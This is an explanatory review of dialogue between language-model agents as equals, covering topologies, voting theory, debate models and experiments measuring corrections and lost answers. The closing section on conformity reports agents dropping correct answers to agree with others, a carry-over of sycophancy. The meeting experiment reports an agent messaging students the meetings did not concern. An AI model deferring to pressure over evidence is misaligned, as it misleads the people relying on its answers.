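# Peer-to-peer dialogue between language-model agents: what it adds to brainstorming and cross-checking, and why it is hard to control

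## What it means for language-model agents to talk as equals

In peer-to-peer dialogue between language-model agents, several agents work on one task by writing messages to each other, with none in charge. Any agent may propose an idea, question another agent's idea, or change its own answer after reading the rest. People build such groups to get more varied ideas than one system produces alone, and to have other agents read every answer so that they may catch mistakes. The usual alternative is a team with a coordinator, an agent or program that assigns the work, collects the results and decides when to stop.

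A language model takes in text and produces text, and an agent is a language model run in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four parts: the model, a set of actions (calls to tools such as a web search or a program that runs code), a memory, and a decision function that maps the history to the next action. The model serves as the decision function by reading the history and picking an action. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds it and its result to the history, which the model reads at the next step. When the history becomes too long for the model to read at once, the program shortens it.

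Agents converse through a program that takes the text one agent has produced and inserts it into the text another is about to read. The receiving model gets the message as more input, alongside its instructions and tool results, and there is no other channel between the agents. As *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) points out, one agent's context (everything the model has before it when it writes) stays closed to the other agents until something transfers it. If an agent reads a crucial file and doesn't mention it, the others learn nothing from it. The agents have to compress what they know into messages, which loses detail, and Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax".

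### Four ways of connecting agents

A group's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes it as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output is visible to another. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four kinds of group.

| Arrangement | Links | How the group reaches a result |
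|---|---|---|
| Independent | None between agents; each sends its output to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs together without comparing them |
| Centralized | The coordinator with each worker | The coordinator divides the task, checks the findings and combines them |
| Decentralized | Every agent with every other | The agents discuss over several rounds and look for consensus |
| Hybrid | The coordinator with each worker, plus some links between workers | The coordinator keeps control, but workers also compare notes |

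Peer-to-peer dialogue is the decentralized arrangement. Hybrid teams also include some dialogue between peers, but under a coordinator, and studies define "hybrid" differently. *Agents that Matter* (2026) uses the same four arrangements as Kim and colleagues, but its hybrid links every worker to every other, while theirs allows only limited contact between workers. Two results about "hybrid" teams may therefore concern rather different groups.

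Links alone do not determine who is in charge. Kim and colleagues separate communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the steering of the work. In a centralized team, the coordinator steers, and the messages carry assignments and findings. Equals communicate and coordinate in the same conversation, since an agent that reports a finding usually also argues for what the group should do next. This makes their work harder to follow. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, credits the centralized design with clear accountability and easy debugging because all the decisions are made in one place. But he also notes that the whole system fails if the central agent gets confused, and that this agent becomes a bottleneck under heavy load.

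The number of links also grows faster among equals. Every pair of *n* equals has a link, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, while a coordinator with *n* workers needs only *n*. For *n* = 4 that is 6 against 4, and for *n* = 10 it is 45 against 10. There are twice as many readings as links, because in each round every one of the *n* equals reads the other *n* − 1 answers. That makes *n*(*n* − 1) readings per round, or 12 for four agents and 90 for ten. Kim and colleagues give a lower figure of *d* · *n* message exchanges over *d* rounds, which is consistent with counting each agent's contribution once per round, however many others read it. The number of readings matters more for the cost of running the group, because a model has to process all the text it receives, counted in tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

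Suppose four agents write 500-token answers and discuss them for three rounds. If each agent reads only the other three agents' latest answers, the group reads 4 × 3 × 500 = 6,000 tokens of other agents' text per round, or 18,000 in total. If each agent also rereads the others' earlier answers, it reads one answer from each of them in the first round, two in the second and three in the third, so the group's total doubles to 36,000.

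### One exchange, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes what has become the standard experiment. Several copies of a model first answer the same question separately. A program then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, so each agent has to check the others' answers and revise its own in the same reply. A round is one cycle in which every agent reads the others' latest messages and replies. The program runs a set number of rounds. Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds in most of their tests.

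Their own example is an arithmetic problem about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent starts with the wrong total, 225, and the other with the right one, 595. After reading both solutions, the mistaken agent adopts the correct number of rubies but keeps its faulty count of emeralds, and arrives at 560. Only after a further prompt do both agents give 595. An agent can thus accept part of a correction and still reach a new wrong answer.

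The agents will probably agree by the end, but Du and colleagues note that nothing in the procedure guarantees it. The models in their tests usually converged, and the researchers describe them as rather "agreeable". A final answer cannot show whether an agent gave way because the other's argument was good or merely because the other disagreed.

An invented example shows the same steps applied to a research idea, which has no answer key. Agents A, B and C are told that towns had fewer night-time bicycle accidents after fitting brighter street lights. Each must propose an explanation and a test. Only C can see the towns' spending records.

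Working separately, A proposes that drivers see cyclists sooner under bright lights, and wants to compare accident counts before and after the change. B suspects that cyclists have moved away from the lit streets, and wants to count riders. C favours A's explanation but objects to A's test after reading it. The spending records show that most of these towns bought the lights with a road-safety grant that also paid for separate cycle lanes. C points out that the grant is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the effect, so A's comparison would attribute the lanes' effect on accidents to the lights.

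A revises its answer to say that lanes protect riders at all hours and lights only after dark, so a better test is to compare the fall in night-time accidents with the fall in daytime accidents on the same streets. B then points out that this comparison is misleading if the lights change how many people ride at night, and asks for accidents per ride instead of accidents per town. In the next round no agent changes anything, and the program ends the discussion.

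The final hypothesis is narrower than any of the three initial ones. It depended on a fact that only C had, and on a proposal by A that gave C a reason to mention that fact. But if A and B had insisted, C might have dropped a correct objection, and nothing in the procedure prevents that.

### What differs from one system to the next

Even when every agent is linked to every other, a system's behavior depends largely on which agents may start a conversation. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a programming framework for groups of agents in which any agent can start or continue an exchange, and an agent that receives a message replies automatically unless a stopping condition holds. However, agents that are allowed to message each other may not do so. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents arranged meetings for a professor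 and several teaching assistants. In the runs where each agent kept one history across all its conversations, every agent could message every other, but the assistants' agents never wrote to each other directly. Everything went through the professor's agent, which acted as a coordinator although nobody had appointed it.

A program running two agents can alternate between them, but with more agents it has to choose who speaks next. As *Automated Social Science* (2024) points out, the number of possible speaking orders grows factorially, from 6 for three agents to 24 for four. Designers have tried several alternatives to a fixed order. AutoGen offers a group-chat manager that selects the next speaker and broadcasts the reply to the others, which restores a little central control to a conversation among equals. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) describes a system in which agents bid for the next turn.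 In *Multi-Party Chat* (2023), each agent judges at the start of every turn whether to speak or stay silent. *When2Speak* (2026) cites work on recorded group conversations which found that models need explicit training to make this judgement.

Agents can send messages directly to each other or post them on a message board, where any agent can read them later. When agents write directly, the links between them determine what each can see, as *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes. With a message board, every agent may be able to read everything even if the group has very few links, so a diagram of the links shows little about how far a claim can spread.

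Systems also differ in what each agent remembers of the conversation. In a coordinator-led system such as *ODSA* (2026), only the coordinator keeps a running memory, and each worker sees just the problem and its own assignment. When agents talk as equals, the designer has to decide whether each one keeps a single history for all its conversations or a separate history for each partner. In the meeting experiment, when the professor's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest on GPT-5.4, the group failed all ten runs with seven assistants and separate histories. This was partly because the professor's agent could not combine what different assistants had told it. With one shared history, the group succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but the professor's agent also began sending updates to students whom the meetings did not concern.

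A person or a program must also decide when the discussion is over. A program can end it after a set number of rounds or once the agents agree. In AutoGen, a developer can cap the number of automatic replies or instruct an agent to write an agreed word when the task is done. Without such a rule, the agents may keep talking. Chugh and colleagues observed two agents exchange more than a hundred messages on average to arrange a single meeting, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking it.

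Most experiments settle all these matters in advance. A program decides who writes and when, and in the procedure of Du and colleagues an agent never chooses to speak. In *PARLEY* (2026), a test in which two agents solve puzzles together, the program alternates between the agents, but each agent decides within its turn when to look, act or send a message. In open systems the agents decide when to write, which causes problems that a script rules out. Chugh and colleagues found that replies cross because an agent starts composing an answer before the latest message has reached it. One agent may then agree to Wednesday just as the agent that asked for Wednesday switches to another day. Results from scripted rounds are therefore good evidence on how well models read and revise, but much weaker evidence on whether an agent would have raised an objection unprompted, or to whom.

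### Origins and neighbouring methods

Research on groups of cooperating programs goes back to the 1980s, as Roitman recounts, but those programs used hand-written rules and fixed message formats. Versions with language models took shape in 2023. Du and colleagues drew on the idea of a "society of minds" and reported gains in arithmetic, school mathematics and factual accuracy. AutoGen turned conversation between agents into a general tool for building software. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites CAMEL, another 2023 framework, as an example of peer-to-peer exchange. It classifies AutoGen as hierarchical, although Wu and colleagues call the framework's automatic replies a decentralized mechanism. AutoGen permits either design, which is one reason why readers can infer little about how a group works from the name of its framework.

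Brainstorming and cross-checking require agents to behave differently. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes brainstorming agents, which make many suggestions and withhold criticism, and round-table agents, which question each other's assumptions and revise their proposals in response. The same group can do both at different times, but an instruction that suits one may undermine the other.

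"Debate" has another meaning in AI safety. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two agents argue against each other before a human judge, who decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. The agents try to win, and neither has to change its mind. Peer-to-peer dialogue has no judge, so the quality of the outcome depends on how well the participants themselves weigh the arguments and revise their positions.

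In independent voting, the agents don't talk to each other. A program samples several answers to one question and takes the most common, a method that papers call self-consistency. It takes little compute, and no agent can mislead another or talk it out of a correct answer. But the program must be able to match and count the answers, so voting suits arithmetic better than hypotheses. In the street-light example, a vote on the first proposals would have chosen A's explanation, with C's support, and the other agents would never have seen the spending records in C's context. Du and colleagues tested debate on reasoning tasks against a majority vote of this kind, a single agent, and a single agent that criticises its own first answer.

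## Theory: when talk can improve on separate answers

A conversation between agents is worth the extra computation only if it does better than a majority vote on their separate answers. The vote's accuracy depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

### Voting and shared errors

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is right in either case, so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives the general rule, known as the Condorcet jury theorem. If independent voters choose between two options and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable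 as the group grows.

If the three agents always err together, the vote gives the same answer as any one of them, and accuracy stays at 70%. If they act as one agent on half of the questions and independently on the other half, accuracy is the average of the two figures, 0.5 × 78.4% + 0.5 × 70% = 74.2%. Adding agents doesn't remove the shared errors. Even with thousands of agents, the vote would almost always be right on the independent half but still right only 70% of the time on the other, so overall accuracy could not exceed 85%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar limit from a more general model, calibrated on the votes of 28 language models.

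Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of voters, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors. In the half-and-half case ρ is 0.5, so three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and adding more agents never raises the effective number above two. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to only about ten (*Odds Law*, 2026). But the formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates and doesn't convert directly into accuracy.

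Copies of one language model share errors even when they don't communicate, because the same questions are hard for all of them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats the copies' answers to a given question as separate random draws from a distribution that changes from question to question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 45% of the time on the other half. Its average is 70%, as before. A vote of three copies raises accuracy on the easy half to 99.3% and lowers it on the hard half to 42.5%. The average is then 70.9%, instead of the 78.4% the vote would reach if the model were right 70% of the time on every question. A vote of very many copies would settle on the answer the model gives most often, so it would get every easy question right and every hard one wrong, for an average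 of 50%. In experiments with 13 open models and up to 30 agents, this account predicted the accuracy of the vote to within half a point on average.

Running agents on different models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random picks. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of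 nine models is worth about 2.2 independent votes.

Still, different models sometimes fail on different questions. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for mistakes in another model's output. They calculated that a perfect judge, who always sided with whichever member of the pair was right, would make 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better member alone. This is compatible with the 60% figure, because Kim, Garg and colleagues looked only at questions on which both models failed, while the perfect judge's advantage comes from questions on which only one did.

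Talk could beat a vote when only one agent is right, because that agent might persuade the others with a good argument. In the example of three independent agents, this happens on 18.9% of questions, and a vote gets all of them wrong. On another 2.7%, no agent is right.

### What a round of discussion has to achieve

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before a round, *a* the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer, and *b* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. After the round, the right answers are those that stayed right, *p*(1 − *b*), plus those that agents corrected, (1 − *p*)*a*. Subtracting *p* gives an identity:

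change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

With *p* = 0.7, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the change is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.025, a gain of 2.5 points. If *b* is 0.10 instead, the group loses 1 point. Because most of the answers were already right, a small chance of misleading an agent can outweigh a much larger chance of correcting one. This problem grows as the agents become more accurate. At *p* = 0.9, the original values of *a* and *b* give a loss of 2.5 points, and *a* has to be nine times *b* to break even.

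The identity holds for any group by definition, and the values of *a* and *b* have to come from experiments. It also measures the average accuracy of the individual agents, which can rise without the group beating a vote. Suppose three independent agents, each 70% accurate, adopt the majority answer. A wrong agent switches if both others are right, so *a* = 0.7² = 0.49, and a right agent switches if both others are wrong, so *b* = 0.3² = 0.09. The change is 0.3 × 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.084, which raises each agent's accuracy from 70% to 78.4%, the same as the vote's. A debate can therefore outperform a single agent and still only match a vote, which takes less computation.

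Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, published a similar identity with the vote as its baseline. For the three independent agents it becomes:

gain over the vote = 0.189*R* + 0.027*N* − 0.784*L*

Here *R* is the chance that the group adopts the right answer when only a minority had it, *N* the chance that it finds a right answer nobody had at first, and *L* the chance that it abandons a right majority. If *R* is 30% and *N* is zero, the group does worse than the vote when *L* is more than about 7%.

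### Why discussion may leave belief unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, proved that under certain assumptions discussion improves nothing on average. Their theory resembles a classic urn problem. Each agent has an urn with balls of several colours, one colour for each possible answer, and it answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. An urn with 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one thus gives the right answer 70% of the time. After reading the group's answers, including its own, the agent adds one ball for each answer in the matching colour. (In the formal version, the ball counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent first draws a set of probabilities from that distribution, and then an answer from those probabilities.)

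With three such agents, the expected number of right answers in a round is 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Each urn then holds 13 balls, of which on average 7 + 2.1 = 9.1 stand for the right answer, and 9.1/13 is again 70%. In any particular discussion, the belief changes, rising to 10/13 (77%) if all three agents answered correctly and falling to 7/13 (54%) if none did. These changes cancel out on average, which makes the belief what mathematicians call a martingale. A vote after the round is slightly less accurate than a vote before it, at 78.0% against 78.4%, because the agents have all read the same answers and are now more likely to be wrong together.

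The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This is true of identical agents that all read each other. If the agents differ, individual beliefs may drift. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief still has no tendency to rise or fall, as long as the agents all read each other and all the urns hold the same number of balls.

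A more questionable assumption is that every answer adds exactly one ball, regardless of the reasons given for it. People often find a correct argument easier to recognise than to produce, as with a proof or the solution to a crossword clue. If the same is true of language-model agents, a right answer should add more to the urn than a wrong one. If a right answer adds two balls and a wrong answer still adds one, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 70% to 73.8% after one round, so discussion helps.

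However, judging arguments better than a coin toss isn't enough. Zhao and colleagues extend the urn theory by giving extra weight to answers that pass a check. They prove that belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the extra weight exceeds the existing belief in it. If a group already holds the right answer with 70% confidence, a check that gives that answer 60% of the extra weight lowers that confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that confidence can also tilt the process if agents express more of it when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models so that their private criticism of what they read favours the truth.

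To show how much such an asymmetry could help, Choi and colleagues froze any agent that reached the right answer. After five rounds, accuracy on formal-logic questions was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. The procedure needs the answer key, so it gives an upper bound on the benefit but can't be used in practice.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether real agents respond to the quality of an argument, using two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, and two sets of questions. They took recorded discussions in which both a right and a wrong answer had come up, held the question and the candidate answers fixed, and varied only the messages that one agent received. In one test, they removed every statement of the answer from a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning and matched the two in length. The correct reasoning left the agent more favourable to the right answer in all four combinations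 of model and question set. In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but this is weaker evidence of judgement because an agent that follows any repeated claim would improve too. The first test is harder to explain by conformity, and it contradicts the assumption that agents only count how many messages support each answer.

The evidence for neutrality is mixed as well. Choi and colleagues describe their agents' average accuracy as essentially flat over five rounds, but accuracy changed in some of their tests. On formal logic, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% for agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, while on arithmetic it rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first round and the second for agents running on Llama 3.1 8B.

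An average may also stay flat either because corrections and new errors cancel, as in the urn theory, or because the agents hardly change their answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) had agents discuss political and social questions that have no right answer, and found that their final choice matched their initial one in more than 90% of comparisons. In two open models whose internal probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the chosen option barely changed even after an objection. These results cannot show whether discussion improves accuracy, but they are hard to reconcile with an urn in which every message counts the same.

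### Shared misconceptions and echoes

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), have a different account of how an agent uses a message. They assume that every question and its answer come from an underlying concept, such as the rules of multiplication or a scene in a film, and that a model infers the concept before it writes. The other agents' responses serve as further clues. After reading a question *x* and responses *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, an agent gives each concept θ a weight proportional to:

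P(θ) × P(*x* | θ) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ)

The first two factors represent what the agent would have inferred alone, and the rest represent the group's influence. Because these influences multiply, repeated messages can have a large effect. Suppose an agent alone favours the right concept over a wrong one by 4 to 1, and each message from a mistaken agent is twice as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one. One such message reduces the odds to 2 to 1, two make them even, and three make them 2 to 1 in favour of the wrong concept. The formula treats the three messages as separate evidence even if they came from three copies of one model with the same misunderstanding.

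Estornell and Liu derive several theorems from this. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the most probable concept approaches zero. As the number of similar responses grows, the next response comes to depend only on their shared concept, and the dissenting answers and the question itself lose their influence. Another theorem concerns misconceptions, cases where, for a given model, a wrong concept usually explains a type of question better than the true one. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. Adding agents is unlikely to help, because models with similar training data will probably share the misconception.

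Estornell and Liu tested the echo effect by showing models eleven responses and varying how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The models became more likely to repeat that answer as its share grew. To counter this, the researchers removed responses that were too similar, kept those most relevant to the question, and had a model refute misconceptions before the next round. For six agents running on GPT-3.5, the combination raised accuracy on a test of school subjects from 74% in ordinary debate to 79%, although some of the measures made results worse when used alone.

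The first two theorems describe the limit of very many agents or messages, while most experiments use three to six agents. The theory also assumes that a message can influence an agent only through the concept it suggests, so it can hardly represent an agent following an argument step by step and finding the flaw in it.

The same kind of theory can also favour debate. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Hu and colleagues (2025) used inferred concepts to prove conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. One condition is that at least one agent's first response fits the true concept better than any other. This is consistent with the martingale result, because a response can then carry more evidence than its answer alone. Which result applies depends on what agents take from each other's messages, which only experiments can determine.

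### When talk should help

Taken together, these arguments favour talk when agents have different information, make different errors and can check each other's arguments.

Talk can most clearly improve on separate answers when the agents have different information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a proof by Shin (2026) that a closed discussion, in which nothing new arrives from outside, cannot increase the total information about the truth. The group can only make better use of what its members already have. Agents that have all read the same material may have little to pool, whereas in the street-light example only one agent had the spending records. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that debate messages help a judge only if they carry information about the answer that the judge lacks. They also prove that a push for consensus does harm when it filters out a disagreement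 that would have changed the verdict. In tests, agents that do have different information often fail to mention what they alone know.

When agents make different errors, it is more likely that at least one starts out right, but the others won't necessarily recognise it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, on competition mathematics, the first vote in all four groups running on OLMo3-7B missed an available right answer on 3% to 6% of the questions. After discussion, all four groups were less accurate than their first votes. *TRACE* (2026) argues that agreement between copies of one model is also poor evidence that they are right. It adds that the mathematical guarantees for formal debate before a judge do not carry over to ordinary discussion between agents.

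Checkable arguments let a lone agent outweigh a majority. Fortuna and Bertalanič had agents revise their answers after reading each other's. In groups of five, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 61.9% on school mathematics, where an agent can redo a calculation. On rough estimates of unknown quantities, accuracy changed by less than a point, which the researchers attribute to the lack of verifiable steps. However, the gain in mathematics overstates the value of talk. The agents first had to answer before giving their reasons, so the later rounds were also their first chance to think before answering, and one peer helped them almost as much as 29 did.

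### What the theory leaves out

None of these models includes tools. An agent that runs a program or searches the web during a discussion brings in new evidence, so the limit on closed discussions no longer applies. A program's output can also settle a dispute that argument would not. But a single agent with the same tool would benefit too, and the formulas do not show how much of the improvement would come from the conversation.

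The theory also covers one question at a time, but in a long task, later steps depend on earlier conclusions. If a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it, agents that get each step right 99% of the time finish correctly 82% of the time, and agents at 98% per step finish correctly 67% of the time. A discussion that lowered accuracy at each step by that one point would therefore lower the success rate by about 15 points, unless the agents repaired earlier mistakes, which the formulas do not cover either.

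Most of the results above track belief in a single correct answer, so they apply least well to open-ended ideas. Choi and colleagues suggest treating similar texts as votes for the same answer, and they found that debate hardly changed the quality scores of news summaries. Those scores measure how closely the wording matches a reference summary, which is of little use for judging whether a hypothesis is new or promising. Fortuna and Bertalanič class brainstorming as an additive task, where the group's result combines all the distinct contributions, and leave it for later work. On such a task, an agent that drops its own proposal to endorse another's makes the group's result smaller, even if the other proposal is better.

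## Experiments on cross-checking answers

Theory does not settle how often a discussion corrects a wrong answer or how often it spoils a right one, but researchers can count both on questions with known answers. Later experiments followed the design of Du and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT on six tasks in 2023. Three tested reasoning: sums with six two-digit numbers, school mathematics, and choosing the next move in a chess game. The others tested factual knowledge: short biographies of computer scientists, legal chess moves, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects that many later experiments also use.

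Debate among three agents beat a single agent on all six tasks. Accuracy rose from 67% to 82% in arithmetic, from 77% to 85% in school mathematics, from 64% to 71% on MMLU, from 66% to 74% in the biographies and from 29% to 45% for legal chess moves. The quality of the chosen chess moves also improved. In some cases all the agents began with wrong answers and still ended with the right one, so a vote on their first answers could not have produced it.

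Du and colleagues gave debate more computation than the alternatives. Their majority vote counted three answers per question, while three debating agents write at least six and read each other's. The vote scored 69% in arithmetic, 13 points below debate. In school mathematics it scored 81% to debate's 85%, with margins of error of 3.5 to 4 points on both scores. The researchers did not test a majority vote on the factual tasks.

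### Debate against a vote of equal size

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, supplied the missing control. They tested 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), most of them small, on 100 questions per test. In each debate, three copies of a model answered the question and then revised their answers twice, for nine answers in total. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives the average accuracy over all 23 models.

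| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The arithmetic test left little room for improvement. On the other three tests, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points, but the vote did about as well or better. The vote was 2.3 points ahead of debate on the common-sense test, which is the only difference between the two methods that chance doesn't easily explain.

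Debate and voting generated the same number of answers, but debate involved reading more text. Counting that reading, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, enough for a vote over about thirty answers, and still did not beat it.

Ferreira and colleagues also repeated the biography task, measuring the share of checkable claims that were correct. Debate scored 55.6%, only one point above a single agent, while nine separate biographies scored 64.6%. That last figure is partly a result of the scoring, which pools the claims from all nine texts, so it is weaker evidence than the results on questions with one answer.

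Small faults in the set-up can decide comparisons as close as these, and many published gains and losses are no larger than the differences described here. For five of the models, the debate transcript grew too long for the space available, and the agents returned empty answers that the scoring program counted as wrong. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points in the affected comparison, but by only 0.1 once Ferreira and colleagues gave the models more room. On GPQA, a set of very hard questions, a different fault helped debate. A limit on the length of reasoning stopped some models before they had finished answering on their own, while debating agents could fall back on each other's conclusions. Debate led by 3.2 points with the limit and trailed by 0.6 without it, though neither difference was statistically significant.

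*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews two other comparisons at a fixed budget. In one, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs that had the same allowance of reasoning tokens, except when the researchers had heavily corrupted the material it read. In the other, debate scored 1.3 points higher than independent voting for the same running time, but that lead is within the margin of uncertainty. In the same experiment, no arrangement of agents running on a model with 8 billion parameters did as well as one answer from the 70-billion version. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) If a larger model is available, switching to it may help more than any amount of discussion among small ones.

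### Corrections, corruptions and second attempts

Debate did no better than the vote, even though the agents corrected each other. Across all agents and questions, Ferreira and colleagues found that discussion turned a wrong answer into a right one in 7.6% of cases and did the reverse in 4.0%, which raises the average agent's accuracy by 3.6 points. But voting also corrects many of these mistakes, because a model often gets a question wrong only some of the time. On a yes-or-no question that a model answers correctly 60% of the time, three separate answers produce a wrong majority in 35% of cases, and nine answers in 27%. Adding six more answers to the vote would therefore have corrected some of the wrong majorities that three agents overturn through discussion.

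Most of the benefit comes from the first exchange. In ten groups of three different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, and was still within half a point of that after three more. On the common-sense questions, accuracy peaked at 81.0% after the first exchange and fell to 78.6% after the fourth. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, varied the number of rounds from one to ten on questions that take several steps of reasoning. With three Llama 3 8B agents, accuracy drifted slightly downwards but jumped in the tenth round, so the trend is not firm. Adding more agents raised accuracy slightly.

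In a debate, every agent also gets a second attempt at the question, which might help regardless of what the others wrote. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effect of trying again from the effect of seeing other agents' answers. Ten copies of a small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers and brief reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

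With Qwen2.5-7B on 100 difficult MMLU questions, accuracy rose from 57.3% for one agent's first answer to 60.7% with debate, 66.7% with self-correction and 65.0% with unrelated reasoning. On 1,017 school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, it rose from 25.6% to 58.8% with debate, 61.0% with self-correction and 63.2% with unrelated reasoning. Almost all of the improvement thus came without any relevant message from another agent. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated both tests with two more models, and debate never beat self-correction, although with Llama-3.1-8B the differences were small enough to be chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

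The large gain from revision in mathematics is partly due to the instructions, which limited the agents' reasoning to four lines, so a second attempt gave them more space. When the researchers allowed one agent ten times as much text, it did as well as the debating group or better.

They also measured how often debating agents corrected a wrong answer and how often they lost a right one.

| Model | Test | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
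|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 15.8% | 21.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Mathematics | 10.7% | 70.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU | 17.7% | 14.8% |

On MMLU, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and changed 12.9% of their right answers to wrong ones, yet the group did worse than agents revising alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the final vote for settling on wrong answers. The accounting identity from the theory gives a simpler explanation. About 60% of the answers were right to begin with, so the corrections raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points and the losses lowered it by 7.7. The debate therefore left the average agent about as accurate as before.

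Ministral-3-8B is the extreme case. In mathematics, its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers, and the group's final accuracy after debate was 20.7%, compared with 24.7% for a single first answer and 48.3% for self-correction. On the problems that self-correction solved and debate did not, an average of 4.8 of the ten agents had started with the right answer. However, the researchers capped replies in mathematics at 350 tokens. The same cap had made 82% of this model's replies unreadable in an early run on MMLU, and they raised it only for that test. Some of the losses in mathematics may therefore have come from replies that were cut off.

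### Conformity

The usual explanation for such losses is conformity, where an agent changes its answer because other agents disagree, regardless of how good their reasons are. Training models on human ratings of their replies tends to make them agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which is known as sycophancy. This tendency may carry over to messages from other agents, since they enter the prompt just as a user's do.

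Bertalanič and Fortuna summarise two papers from 2025 that found such a carry-over. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield report that accuracy can fall during a debate even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones, because agents switch from right answers to wrong ones under pressure from the others. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, by Yao, Shang and colleagues, formally defines sycophancy between agents and reports that it makes groups agree too early and leaves them less accurate than a single agent.

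Chen and colleagues observed the same thing in pairs. When they told a strong and a weak model to seek consensus, the strong one often gave up a correct judgement, and the pair scored close to the average of the two models' individual scores. When the agents disagreed, which answer prevailed depended little on which was right.

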